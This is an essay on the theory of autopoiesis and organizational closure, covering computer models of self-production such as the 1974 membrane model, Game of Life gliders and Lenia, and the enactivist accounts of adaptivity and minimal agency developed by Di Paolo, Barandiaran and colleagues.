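- A closed system in thermodynamics exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings, whereas an organizationally closed cell has to exchange both.
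- Operational closure is usually another name for organizational closure, although some writers reserve it for the running processes and use "organizational" for the abstract relations.
- Closure to information, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, belongs to systems that take in energy but no information or control.
- Cyclic closure was the psychologist Jean Piaget's term for the circular order that an organism keeps while it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings.
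- Catalytic closure, due to Stuart Kauffman, holds in a set of molecules when members of the set catalyse the formation of every other member that needs a catalyst.
- Closure to efficient causation, due to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, means that an organism itself makes whatever does the making in it, such as its catalysts.
- Metabolic closure applies Rosen's idea to the network of reactions in a cell.
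- Semantic closure, due to the physicist Howard Pattee, is the mutual dependence between a description, such as a gene, and the machinery that reads it.
- Closure of constraints, as Montévil and Mossio (2015) define it, holds when the things that channel an organism's processes depend on and maintain one another, although the processes themselves stay open to the environment.

### "Purposeless systems"

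Maturana and Varela call living systems "purposeless systems". They think that when we say the heart beats in order to circulate the blood, we are comparing the heart's activity with a state of the whole body that we have in mind, and attributing that comparison to the heart. Maturana gives an example in which A acts on B, B acts on C, and the production of D falls as a result. An observer who sees the whole chain may say that A controls the production of D. But each component interacts only with its neighbours, and "control" describes the chain from outside. If he is right, the same applies to the loop in which a cell's end product shuts down its own production. For Maturana and Varela, talk of purpose is a quick way to tell a listener what sort of machine one has in mind, but it does not identify anything that makes the machine work.

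Maturana and Varela say that an autopoietic system subordinates all its changes to maintaining its organization, which sounds like a purpose. They mean that a system ends when a change destroys its organization. Any living system we observe has therefore undergone only changes that preserved it, and explaining this does not require an aim.

The early theory of autopoiesis offers no account of agency. A bacterium may swim towards sugar or drift there on a current, and it survives either way. The theory has no way to distinguish swimming, as something the bacterium does, from drifting, as something that happens to it. It also has no intrinsic norms, since it distinguishes only between systems that continue and systems that disintegrate, and does not count disintegration as failure. The argument that an agent needs something at stake, and therefore has to maintain itself, cannot rest on this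 early version, because its inventors rejected the idea that self-maintenance puts something at stake for a system.

Maturana and Varela say that a cell's individuality does not depend on an observer, since the cell makes its own boundary. But then the conditions under which the cell continues or falls apart do not depend on an observer either. Saying that some of these conditions are *good* for the cell is a further step, but it isn't obvious that this step requires an observer.

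In 1972 Maturana and Varela dismissed talk of codes and information in the cell as misleading. By 1979, according to the Encyclopaedia Autopoietica, Varela was asking when such talk is permissible, and he allowed an event to count as a symbol if it abbreviates a lawful chain of events inside the system's organizational closure. Varela (1997) went much further and wrote that closure gives an organism a perspective, and that living systems "bring forth significance". In 2002 he and Weber claimed that organisms really are purposive.

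### The arrow and the circle

Villalobos and Ward (2014), in *Living Systems*, argue that the enactivists made the theory less coherent by adding purpose to it. They mainly criticize Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), in which autonomy means both self-determination and organizational closure.

Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines itself, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Villalobos and Ward answer with Maturana's view that every physical system determines its own changes. Pressing a button starts a tape recorder, but the recorder's construction determines what it does next. If Maturana is right, self-determination does not distinguish cells from cash machines.

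They argue that closure does not supply a purpose either. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves, so its activity forms a loop through the environment. The loop has no starting point and is not directed at anything. We see the bacterium as directed at its surroundings because we observe it from that part of the loop.

Thompson also relies on a third clause in his version of Varela's definition, that a closed system determines which interactions with the environment are possible for it. For example, sucrose is food only because of the bacterium's metabolism. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is also both circular and selective, since it maintains itself and uses oxygen but not nitrogen. Yet nobody thinks that oxygen matters to the flame, although Mossio and colleagues come close by finding a norm in it. Closure and selectivity may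 produce a purpose together even if neither does alone, but Villalobos and Ward say that enactivists still have to explain why. They leave open whether some other argument could justify the enactivist view.

Enactivists can draw a reply from Varela's 1997 article and from work that Villalobos and Ward mention but do not discuss. Varela grants that, mechanistically, interactions occur between components, but he says they have consequences for the identity of the whole. This makes the loop asymmetric, since the bacterium's network builds and repairs the bacterium but does not build the sucrose in the pond. Villalobos and Ward accept that an organism has a physical boundary, but they set it aside to look at the sensorimotor loop by itself. Their argument therefore works against anyone who tries to derive a purpose from that loop alone, as Thompson sometimes seems to, but is much weaker against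 someone who starts from the cell's production of itself.

The asymmetry gives us a reason to treat the bacterium as the centre of the loop, but it does not show that anything is good or bad for the bacterium, since a river also depends on rain. Enactivists distinguish the bacterium from a flame by its adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo added to the theory in 2005. Unlike a flame, a bacterium can detect that its situation is getting worse and do something about it. I would not call the enactivist position incoherent, but the purposes it attributes to organisms come from what enactivists added to autopoiesis, not from organizational closure.

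## Computer models of self-production, from 1974

Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis without naming particular molecules, so they could try to build an example out of something much simpler than chemistry. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela compares researchers who build lifelike systems to test claims about life with those in artificial intelligence who build machines to test claims about thought. A programmer has to write some features into a model before it will run, so how much the model supports a claim about life depends on which features the programmer wrote in and which arose when the program ran.

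### A membrane on a grid

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) describes a computer model on a two-dimensional grid. Each position is empty or holds substrate, a catalyst or a link. Catalysts turn substrate into links, which can join into chains. The grid starts full of substrate, apart from one or more catalysts, and the program then repeats five steps.

1. Each empty position picks one of its four neighbours at random, and the element there moves in. A link in a chain cannot move, but substrate directly behind it can slip through it into the empty position.
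2. Each free link (one that has not joined a chain) tries to move to a random neighbouring position. It can push substrate aside or swap places with it, but it cannot displace a catalyst or another link.
3. Each catalyst moves in the same way. It can also displace free links, but it cannot cross a chain.
4. If a catalyst has two adjoining pieces of substrate next to it, it turns them into one link, which leaves an empty position. It makes at most one link per step.
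5. Every link, free or joined, has the same small chance of decaying back into substrate.

Whenever a catalyst makes a link or a free link moves, the link bonds with neighbouring links if it can. A link can have at most two bonds, which must be at least 90 degrees apart, so chains do not branch or fold back sharply.

Sometimes a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst. Substrate can still get in, but the catalyst and the new links cannot get out. When a link in the ring decays, a free link inside may drift into the gap and close it. The links that repair the ring are nearby because the ring holds them in.

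The three authors found that a ring lasts only if each link's chance of decay is below about 0.01 per step. A ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space, so at that rate the smallest ring loses a link about every ten steps. A ring of a hundred links would lose about one every step, and a single catalyst can make at most one link per step. Decay therefore limits how large a ring can grow, although no rule refers to size.

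The reaction rules and the catalyst are built into the model, while the closed ring, its position and its repair arise as the model runs. The model therefore makes its own boundary but not the catalyst at its centre, which never decays, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. The 1974 paper includes a six-step test for autopoiesis, whose last step requires a system to produce its own components. But the test exempts components that play a permanent and necessary part in producing others, and the model passes only because this exemption covers the catalyst.

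The model also leaves out energy and has no adaptivity. The catalyst follows the same rule whether the ring is whole or broken, so a break is repaired only if a link happens to drift into the gap.

### The unpublished rule

In the 1990s Barry McMullin set out to rebuild the model with newer simulation software. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the results that Varela, Maturana and Uribe had reported. Varela let him use FORTRAN IV source code from an early version, where he found an interaction missing from every published description. This interaction, which McMullin and Varela (1997) call chain-based bond inhibition, stops a free link from bonding while the link is beside an unbroken stretch of chain.

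Under the published rules, two free links bond as soon as they meet inside the ring, and bonded links cannot move. The inside of the ring therefore tends to fill with stuck fragments, leaving few loose links to reach a gap. The extra rule keeps links loose until they come to one. McMullin and Varela's new version, which included the rule, produced rings that formed spontaneously and persisted.

The missing rule does not undermine the claim that a very simple system can be autopoietic. But for 23 years, anyone who followed the published instructions lacked a rule that the result depended on. Self-repair also looks less like an easy consequence of production, bonding and decay, since somebody had to add a rule that saves the links for repairs.

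### The glider in the Game of Life

The 1974 rules were meant to produce a membrane. Randall Beer has instead looked for self-production in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented for other reasons. Each cell of an infinite grid is on or off. At each step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, an off cell turns on if exactly three are, and all remaining cells are off.

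A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on, and it reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells do not move, so a glider, like a flame, keeps its form while its material changes. Gliders can form on their own from random starting patterns.

Beer treats what happens at each cell as a process, like a chemical reaction. The cell and its eight neighbours are the reactants, and the cell's next state is the product. The four types of process are a cell turning on, turning off, staying on and staying off. One process supports another if its product is one of the other's reactants at the next step. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, traced these links for a glider in any surroundings and found a network of 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies. Of these processes, 32 support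 nothing else in the network, and Beer and colleagues compare their products to waste. The other 320 form a closed network in the sense that organizational closure requires.

A glider's on cells go through the right changes only if the cells around them are off. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, therefore counts these off cells as part of the glider, and as its boundary. The glider does less to produce this boundary than a bacterium does to produce its membrane. Cells in an empty part of the grid stay off anyway, so most of the boundary is already there when the glider arrives. Beer could reply that an off cell beside the glider has on neighbours, so whether it stays off depends on the glider's shape.

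Another 24 cells surround the glider and its boundary. Each can be on or off, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible patterns. A glider alternates between two forms, a "wedge" and a "rocket", and Beer tested every pattern on both. Of these, 16,683,428 patterns destroy both forms. The wedge survives 72,440 patterns and the rocket 22,496, with a small overlap.

Beer derives the different effects of the survivable patterns from Conway's rules. Some patterns, for example, make a wedge reverse direction. For one kind of reversal, an off cell must stay off even though three of its neighbours in the glider are on. Three would normally turn it on, so this reversal can happen only if a fourth neighbour, outside the glider, is also on. A pattern that merely turns a wedge may destroy a rocket. This is a precise case of Maturana and Varela's claim that the environment triggers a change but the system's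 own structure determines what the change is.

Most gliders that survive the first step do not last. Beer took the 72,440 cases in which a wedge survives the first step, left the rest of the grid empty, and continued the simulation. Only 4,458 still contained the glider after the second step, and 2,241 after the tenth.

In most models of living things, the programmer decides when the organism dies, perhaps by setting a minimum concentration for some chemical. Beer and colleagues instead derive the glider's limits of viability from its network of processes. This supports the tradition's claim that a system's own organization can fix the conditions under which it continues to exist. They admit that they still made one choice themselves, which was to treat a glider as gone if its organization breaks down for even one step. The limits would be different if a pattern that broke up and immediately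 re-formed counted as the same glider.

Beer also calls survivable surroundings "good" for the glider and lethal ones "bad". Di Paolo had objected that survival and destruction alone do not allow for *better* or *worse*. Beer answers that each state in which the glider survives affects what it can survive next, so its situation implicitly has a different value in different states. He concludes that the theory may not need a separate notion of adaptivity.

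This conclusion seems hasty. A wedge is hardier than a rocket, but an undisturbed wedge turns into a rocket at the next step whatever is nearby, and nothing in it acts to prevent the change. Beer and colleagues later noted that the glider cannot sense the more distant cells that help determine its limits. Beer may still be right that a richer system could regulate itself without a dedicated mechanism, but the glider is not an example. Later models of bacteria whose swimming depends on the state of their metabolism are better candidates.

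### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish three kinds of precariousness: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. To tell them apart, they ask which aspects of a system are "hardwired" by its definition, and so cannot break down, and which emerge, and so need continual maintenance.

Systemic fragility is a property of the individual as a whole. Beer and colleagues explain that an individual has it only if its identity emerges from some underlying material into which it can dissolve again. The glider is systemically fragile because its cells remain when the pattern breaks up. The ring in the 1974 model is too, but its catalyst is not, because no rule allows a catalyst to fall apart.

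Processual fragility concerns the processes that make up the system, and thermodynamic fragility concerns its energy supply. The ordinary Game of Life has no equivalent of energy, and every cell updates at every step without using anything up. To make a glider thermodynamically fragile, a programmer would have to make updating depend on something that could run out. The same chemistry makes a bacterium fragile in all three ways.

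### Langton and life as form

Christopher Langton, a computer scientist who helped to found the field of artificial life, argued in 1989 that life is a property of form, not matter. He reasoned that no single molecule in a cell is alive, and that life appears only when the molecules interact in the right way. If a programmer gave artificial elements the same roles and let them interact, he argued, the resulting process should be alive in the same sense as an organism. One of his examples was Craig Reynolds's "boids", simulated birds that follow simple rules for staying close to their neighbours without colliding. Langton held that boids really flock, even though they are not real birds.

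The example works because flocking is a pattern of movement, and anything that moves can flock. Simulated digestion, however, does not digest any food. Langton's argument holds only if life is more like flocking than like digestion, and the example does not establish that.

According to the 1974 paper, the phenomena of autopoiesis stay the same if physical space is replaced with another space and molecules with other entities. This seems at first to support him, but Maturana and Varela applied the word "living" only to autopoietic systems in physical space, so on their view the ring on the grid is autopoietic but not alive. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, also accepts chemical autopoiesis in physical space as necessary and sufficient for life.

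Requiring self-production to occur in physical space excludes every simulated organism by definition, and Langton could fairly ask why physical space should matter so much. One possible answer is that real cells are precarious. Their parts decay whatever anyone decides, whereas links in the 1974 model decay because a programmer wrote a rule that makes them. Researchers still dispute whether simulated patterns are autonomous or only represent autonomy.

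### Replicators and moving patterns

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for self-copying programs that nobody had written. They began with a large "soup" of random 64-byte strings. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite its own text, and cut it in two again. Although the researchers did not reward any behaviour, self-copying programs tended to arise and take over the soup, with or without random mutations. This happened in several simple programming languages, but not in one minimal language where self-copying programs are also possible.

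Copying arises in this experiment, but the researchers defined the individuals in advance by fixing the length of each string and where it ends. A string that does nothing stays as it is until a mutation or another program changes it, so no string has to act to keep existing, and only the line of copies persists by being active.

This is very different from autopoiesis. Antikythera's *Survival* treats replication, or more precisely self-construction, as the minimum function of a dynamically stable form of life, whereas Maturana and Varela put the individual before replication. The experimenters supply the individuals in the soup, so the result cannot show that Maturana and Varela are wrong.

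Work on Lenia comes closer to self-maintenance. Lenia, introduced by Bert Chan, is a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which cells take intermediate values and change gradually. Some of its patterns hold together and move, as gliders do. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes a search for patterns that also withstand disturbances. The search used machine learning to adjust Lenia's rules and starting patterns, keeping a variety of results and making the tests gradually harder. It found patterns that move among obstacles, react to collisions and keep their shape, even under some conditions that were not part of the search. None of these patterns has a separate body or sensor, and each cell responds only to its surroundings.

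These patterns recover from far more than a glider can. The researchers selected them for moving and staying intact, so that aim came from the search, not from the rules of Lenia. That alone need not disqualify them, since natural selection also favoured bacteria that survive.

It is less clear whether their processes form a closed network. Beer and colleagues could list a glider's processes because the Game of Life has separate cells and time steps, but they say it is not yet clear how to do the same for a continuous system like Lenia. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends their analysis to RealLife, in which space is continuous but each point is either on or off.

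## From self-production to agency, 2002 to 2014

Weber and Varela claimed in 2002 that self-production is enough to give an organism purposes. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that a system either conserves its autopoiesis or loses it, with nothing in between. A bacterium surrounded by sugar and one a few minutes from starvation are both conserving it, so autopoiesis alone gives no sense in which the starving one is worse off. Its death doesn't make it worse off either, since after death there is no living system left for the loss to be bad for.

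Di Paolo kept autopoiesis and added a property he called adaptivity. Over the next decade, he and others developed the combination into a definition of agency.

### Adaptivity

Di Paolo calls a system adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, it can regulate its own states and its interactions with the environment when it nears the edge of its region of viability. The system has to distinguish between moving towards the edge and moving away from it, and slow or reverse any movement towards the edge to avoid crossing it.

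Suppose a cell dies if its energy reserve falls below 20 units (the numbers here are invented). The sugar around it has run out, its reserve stands at 60, and it is losing 5 units a minute. If nothing changes, it dies after eight minutes. A second cell is in the same position, but when its reserve falls to 40, the fall switches on enzymes that digest another sugar. For two minutes it loses only 2 units a minute, and from then on it gains 3. Its reserve never falls below 36 and is back at 60 after fourteen minutes.

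After three minutes, both cells have 45 units and are losing them equally fast. They differ only in that the second has a process that the fall will trigger. In this example, "worse" means closer to the edge or moving towards it, and the second cell's own activity depends on the difference between better and worse. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Di Paolo, who uses the same sequence to mark where an action begins and ends. An action starts when the system senses the bad tendency, builds up as the adaptive mechanism switches on, succeeds when the tendency reverses, and dies away as the mechanism switches off.

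Adaptivity is different from having large reserves. A cell that started with 100 units would last sixteen minutes without doing anything. Adaptivity is also different from springing back, as a candle flame does after a draught flattens it. The flame recovers through the same combustion that was already under way, whereas the second cell starts a process that was not running before. The philosopher Mark Bickhard drew a similar distinction, which *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) explains. A self-maintenant system contributes to the conditions it needs, and a recursively self-maintenant system can also switch between ways of doing so as conditions change.

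A laptop dims its screen when its battery runs low, so it too detects movement towards a limit and slows it down. But reaching that limit does not end the laptop's existence, because it will work again when someone plugs it in. In Di Paolo's account, adaptivity therefore does not replace self-production. Self-production gives a system a limit beyond which it ceases to exist, and adaptivity lets the system detect that it is approaching that limit and counteract the movement.

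### Constitutive and interactive autonomy

Adaptivity concerns what a system does in its environment, which the early theory of autopoiesis hardly covered. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, had already defined a kind of autonomy that belongs to behaviour. A system has it when it keeps its essential variables within viable limits by modulating its own interaction with the environment, using processes partly decoupled from metabolism. The nervous system works this way. A fly needs its metabolism to move its legs, for example, but the pattern of electrical signals that moves them is distinct from metabolic processes such as tissue repair.

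Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, put the contrast in general terms, separating constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system makes and maintains itself, from behavioural autonomy. They found no agreement in artificial life about what autonomy is, and complained that people tended either to play down the differences between artificial and biological agents or to treat them as absolute. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, called the second aspect "interactive", the term used here, and argued that theorists following Maturana and Varela had neglected it. Interactive autonomy concerns how a system regulates its exchanges with its environment.

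Vernon and colleagues present behavioural and constitutive autonomy as the axes of a graph. The behavioural axis runs from full dependence on human help to systems that need no help and set their own goals. Anything without organizational closure is at the bottom of the constitutive axis, however capable its behaviour, and systems above that point differ in how much they contribute to their own maintenance. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, avoids the stairs and returns to its charger is some way along the behavioural axis, but it is at the bottom of the constitutive axis because none of this activity produces its motors, casing or circuits.

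The tradition also holds that interactive autonomy needs constitutive autonomy, which is puzzling if a robot can have the first without the second. The argument is that a system can regulate its exchanges on its own behalf only if it has an intrinsic norm, and that only a system that must keep itself going has such a norm. The vacuum cleaner's makers chose its standard, a clean floor.

The argument holds only if interactive autonomy means acting on one's own behalf. In this stricter sense it requires constitutive autonomy, and the vacuum cleaner has neither. Engineers use the term to mean independence from human help, which a system can have without constitutive autonomy, and the vacuum cleaner is an example. Writers who move between the two senses can make it seem that robots have part of what organisms have and lack only the rest, but whether they do is in dispute.

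Vernon and colleagues add a more practical, two-way link. An animal cannot cope with danger unless its nerves and hormones have prepared its body, and its body cannot keep repairing itself unless its behaviour secures food and safety. They nevertheless call constitutive processes more fundamental than behaviour.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start their definition from the claim, which they expect nobody to dispute, that agency involves at least a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They take a condition from each part of this claim.

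The first condition is individuality, meaning that an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer may form a "workplace", but only because someone finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide what to include in it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to define its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

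Barandiaran and colleagues want to show that every agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, but that argument shows only that some individuals must do so without help, or the series would never start. A person who marks herself off could draw the line around a robot, and the series would stop with her. To exclude the robot, they need their further claim that a boundary assigned by others cannot give a system anything of its own to act for.

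The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of a change in how it and the environment interact. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simpler accounts of this asymmetry. The first is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions. A gliding bird uses the wind's energy and steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding is surely something it does. The second relies on statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment. Such signs do little to distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity and air resistance dominate both cases equally for nearly the whole descent.

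They settle on modulation, meaning that the system changes some of the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. With S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment, they write, in slightly different notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T

The first two lines are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both states, under a set of conditions Q. The third line is asymmetrical because the system's own state changes p, some part of Q, over a limited time. The diver's leg muscles change her relation to the ground, and from then on she is in free fall. The same muscle movements a metre back from the edge would only have made her hop, so the effect of an action also depends on conditions in Q that she does not control.

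The third condition is normativity. The modulation must follow a norm that the system itself generates and can fail to meet. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues call modulation *regulation* when there is something it has to achieve.

They try the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Does it mark itself off? | Is it the source of the change? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? |
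|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent. Osmosis shows most clearly why the second condition is needed. Water may cross the membrane in the direction the cell needs, but it would cross any similar membrane the same way, so the movement is not something the cell does.

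Barandiaran and colleagues also try to specify what sort of organization would meet these conditions. Under their fuller definition, an agent is an organizationally closed network of precarious processes, which may be chemical reactions or habits, and it depends on conditions that in turn depend on the environment. It also modulates a particular interaction in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes. Such a network distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own dependencies, and its norm comes from the fact that some changes threaten it while others do not.

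### A bacterium and a patient

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. The cell moves roughly in a straight line when they turn one way, but when some of them reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a more or less random direction. If the sugar concentration has been rising, the cell reverses its flagella less often, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down. Over many runs it ends up where there is more sugar. Biologists call movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis.

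The cell produces its own enzymes and membrane, so it meets the condition of individuality. It changes course by changing how often its flagella reverse, not because the sugar pulls it. This alters what the cell will meet next, so the cell is the source of the modulation. The norm comes from its metabolism, which will stop if the supply of nutrients fails.

The bacterium has no information about where it is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has only a series of stronger and weaker concentrations, which vary with how its flagella move. "Up the gradient" is therefore an observer's description. The norm still holds, because the cell needs sugar whether or not anything in it corresponds to a direction in space.

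A man lying unconscious after an operation still maintains himself as an individual, since his cells go on repairing and replacing themselves. When a nurse adjusts his drip, turns him to prevent sores, and covers him when his temperature drops, her actions serve norms that come from his body, which needs fluid and warmth to survive. But she is the source of the changes, so he is not the agent of the nursing. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same of a patient during surgery. If the man wakes up and presses the call button, he becomes an agent in that interaction, because their definition makes something an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment, not once and for all.

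The same man may have been sweating the whole time. Sweating changes how his body exchanges heat with the air, it keeps his temperature within viable limits, and his body brings it about. All three conditions hold, yet few people would call sweating something he does, especially while he is unconscious. Barandiaran and colleagues think the conditions are jointly sufficient for agency because they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent, but the sweating man is a fairly ordinary candidate for such a system.

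They could accept that he is a minimal agent with respect to his sweat, since they say they are defining only a minimal notion of agency. They could also appeal to a requirement they call implicit in the definition, which is that the agent must regulate its interactions as a whole and not through one subsystem following a fixed rule. This requirement may exclude sweating, though sweating responds to signals from much of the body. But it could also exclude much of bacterial swimming, as biologists usually understand it.

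### Steering by metabolism

In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Receptors in the cell's membrane detect a chemical and send a signal to the flagella, whether or not the cell can use the chemical. In most later work on bacterial chemotaxis, researchers assumed that it does not depend on metabolism. Such a cell might well starve while following a chemical that does not nourish it. The table therefore specifies a bacterium whose *metabolism* guides its swimming.

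Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated the simplest such cell they could. Its metabolism was a small set of reactions that used material and energy from the surroundings to make more of their own catalyst. The amount of that catalyst influenced how the cell swam. The cell had no receptor for food and responded only to the state of its own metabolism.

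This was enough for the simulated cell to perform chemotaxis, moving towards what its metabolism needed and away from substances that interfered with it. It needed no separate rule for each chemical, because anything that sped up or slowed down its metabolism could affect its swimming. The model also reproduced several patterns that microbiologists had recently reported in real bacteria whose chemotaxis depends on metabolism.

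The three modellers offered the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows that a very simple metabolism can steer a cell usefully. It is weaker evidence about how much real bacterial movement works this way. The programmers also made the catalyst influence the swimming, while a living cell has to build its flagella and the machinery that connects them to the rest of the cell.

The model does suggest an experiment to distinguish cells that steer by their metabolism from cells that steer by receptors. If an experimenter blocks the enzyme that digests a particular sugar, the first kind should stop seeking that sugar and the second should carry on. Cummins (2014) complains in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* that there is no litmus test for whether a goal comes from the system or from outside. He says that the chemotactic bacterium of enactivist writing, described as a mechanism, is no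 different from a machine that somebody designed, and that we see it as an agent only because we know that swimming keeps it alive. Blocking the enzyme would at least test whether the state of the metabolism governs the behaviour, which is a fact about the mechanism.

A cell that steers by receptors is hard to classify. Its swimming usually helps to maintain it, so it meets the wording of the 2009 definition. But the subsystem that controls its swimming follows much the same rule whether the cell is thriving or starving, which counts against the cell being an agent if the whole agent has to be involved. Barandiaran and colleagues list as an open question the status of reflexes and other adaptive behaviour whose mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism. Until they answer it, only some bacteria are secure examples of agents, though bacteria are the tradition's favourite example.

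### Establishing a norm and following it

*Norm-establishing and norm-following in autonomous agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2014) distinguishes the process that establishes a system's norm from the process by which the system follows it. For example, a starving bacterium still needs food even when it swims toward a chemical it cannot use. In the paper's simulated cell, a minimal metabolism establishes the norm, and a gradient-climbing mechanism may or may not follow it.

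They first worked out what would happen to the metabolism at different environmental levels of the resource. The cell is viable in one region of the resulting map. In another, which they call precarious, it is still alive but will die unless the environment changes. They then defined a "normative field" as the change in the environment that would bring the cell back into the viable region. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects are positively correlated with this field.

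Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a food level of 10 a cell with more than 30 units of catalyst recovers, while a cell with fewer runs down because its catalyst decays faster than it can make more. A cell with 25 units is still alive but will die if the food level stays at 10. If it needs a level of 14 to survive, the normative field at that point is +4. Swimming to a level of 12 takes the cell in the right direction but not far enough, and swimming to a level of 8 makes its situation worse.

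Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis did not allow for degrees. This analysis quantifies them, so a cell that needs 4 more units of food is worse off than one that needs 1. It also allows for error, because the field is the same whatever the cell does. Otherwise, any behaviour of the cell might count as setting its norm, and the cell could never be wrong.

The analysis does not answer the objection already raised about the flame, that a need is not yet an "ought". A cell with 25 units will run down unless the food level rises to 14, but a lake will also dry up unless it rains. Calling the difference a *normative* field does not turn the need into an "ought".

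The tradition's best reply is to claim less. A need does not entail a norm in the sense of a reason or an obligation, and the cell has neither. But a need can supply a norm in the sense of a standard by which the system's activity can succeed or fail, provided that this activity is what meets or fails to meet the need. A lake does not satisfy this condition because it does nothing to bring rain. A candle flame does meet its needs for a while by burning, but it cannot regulate itself, so it is at best a borderline case. On this reading, much of the reason for speaking of success and failure is that the system follows the norm, not that it establishes it.

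One can still ask why the standard should be the system's survival. Many cells in the human body destroy themselves when damaged, in an orderly process that protects the rest of the body. If the cell's norm is to survive, it fails by that norm when it destroys itself. If its norm is to serve the body, the norm does not come from the cell's own conditions of existence. Defenders of the survival standard would probably say that a cell in a body is only partly an individual, but then the norm depends on where the individual ends.

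### Where the system ends

A kitten is not an agent when its mother moves it close to her to keep it warm, because the change comes from outside it. Cummins suggests drawing the system's boundary around the whole family, which places the source of the movement inside the system, so that the family seems to be acting. He does not insist that the family is an agent, and concedes that a cat and her kittens may not be a good example of an autonomous system. He argues that whether something is an agent depends on how someone frames the observation.

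Cummins makes a related objection about the tremor, which Barandiaran and colleagues attribute at one point to the body and at another to the person. He thinks neither is right, because the tremor arises in some smaller system within the body that has begun to oscillate, and he considers confusing a body with a person a serious mistake. He adds that in doubles tennis, some of what happens makes sense as the behaviour of a body, and some only as the behaviour of a pair.

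Barandiaran and colleagues treat processes that depend on one another as parts of the same system. A process that the system depends on, but that does not depend on the system, belongs to the environment, as the sun does for an oak. By this rule, a beaver's dam seems to be part of the beaver, because the beaver relies on the pond behind the dam for safety and the dam would fall apart without beavers to repair it. Barandiaran and colleagues ask, without answering, whether features of the environment that depend on the agent in this way should count as part of the agent.

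They could say that a beaver may survive without its dam and build another, but cannot survive without a liver. That would keep the dam outside the boundary, but the boundary would then be a matter of how strong the dependence is and over what period. They have already accepted that autonomous systems can overlap and contain one another, so the same event may belong to several.

An observer chooses whether to study the kitten or the family, and whether to do so over minutes or years. But whether the kitten's cells would survive without its blood, or the mother without the kittens, does not depend on the observer. The mother would survive, which is a good reason to doubt that the family is an individual in the way the kitten is. Cummins shows that the question "who acted?" can have more than one true answer, but not that every answer is acceptable.

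He also suspects that the asymmetry condition is circular, because saying that a system "modulates" something already seems to describe it as an agent. But Barandiaran and colleagues define modulation without presupposing an agent, as a system-dependent change in the constraints on an interaction. By this definition, a melting ice sheet modulates how much sunlight it absorbs. Modulation is therefore common in nature, and the account must rely mostly on its other conditions to distinguish agents from systems such as ice sheets.

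### Barandiaran's restatement in 2026

The asymmetry is harder to measure than to define. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a parameter, which a system can modulate, or as another variable in a symmetrical interaction. The diver's contact with the ground could be modelled either way. They thought a more principled account would have to connect the asymmetry with norms.

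Barandiaran returned to the problem in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, published in 2026 in a journal volume dated 2025. He keeps the three conditions but renames the second "causal asymmetry". An individual that is not the source of an interaction is a patient, in the older sense of something that is acted on.

His simplest agent is now a protocell, a hypothetical forerunner of living cells. Its metabolism consists of three reactions. A turns into B and a waste product, B turns into C and a membrane molecule, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A, which restarts the cycle. The membrane molecules assemble into an enclosure around the cycle. Norms come from how the parts depend on one another. B has to yield membrane molecules fast enough to replace those that decay, and the membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell does not burst but quickly enough that the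 cycle does not stop. A cell that also adjusts how much its membrane lets through to stay within those limits begins to act, although Barandiaran thinks we recognise agency more readily in a cell that swims.

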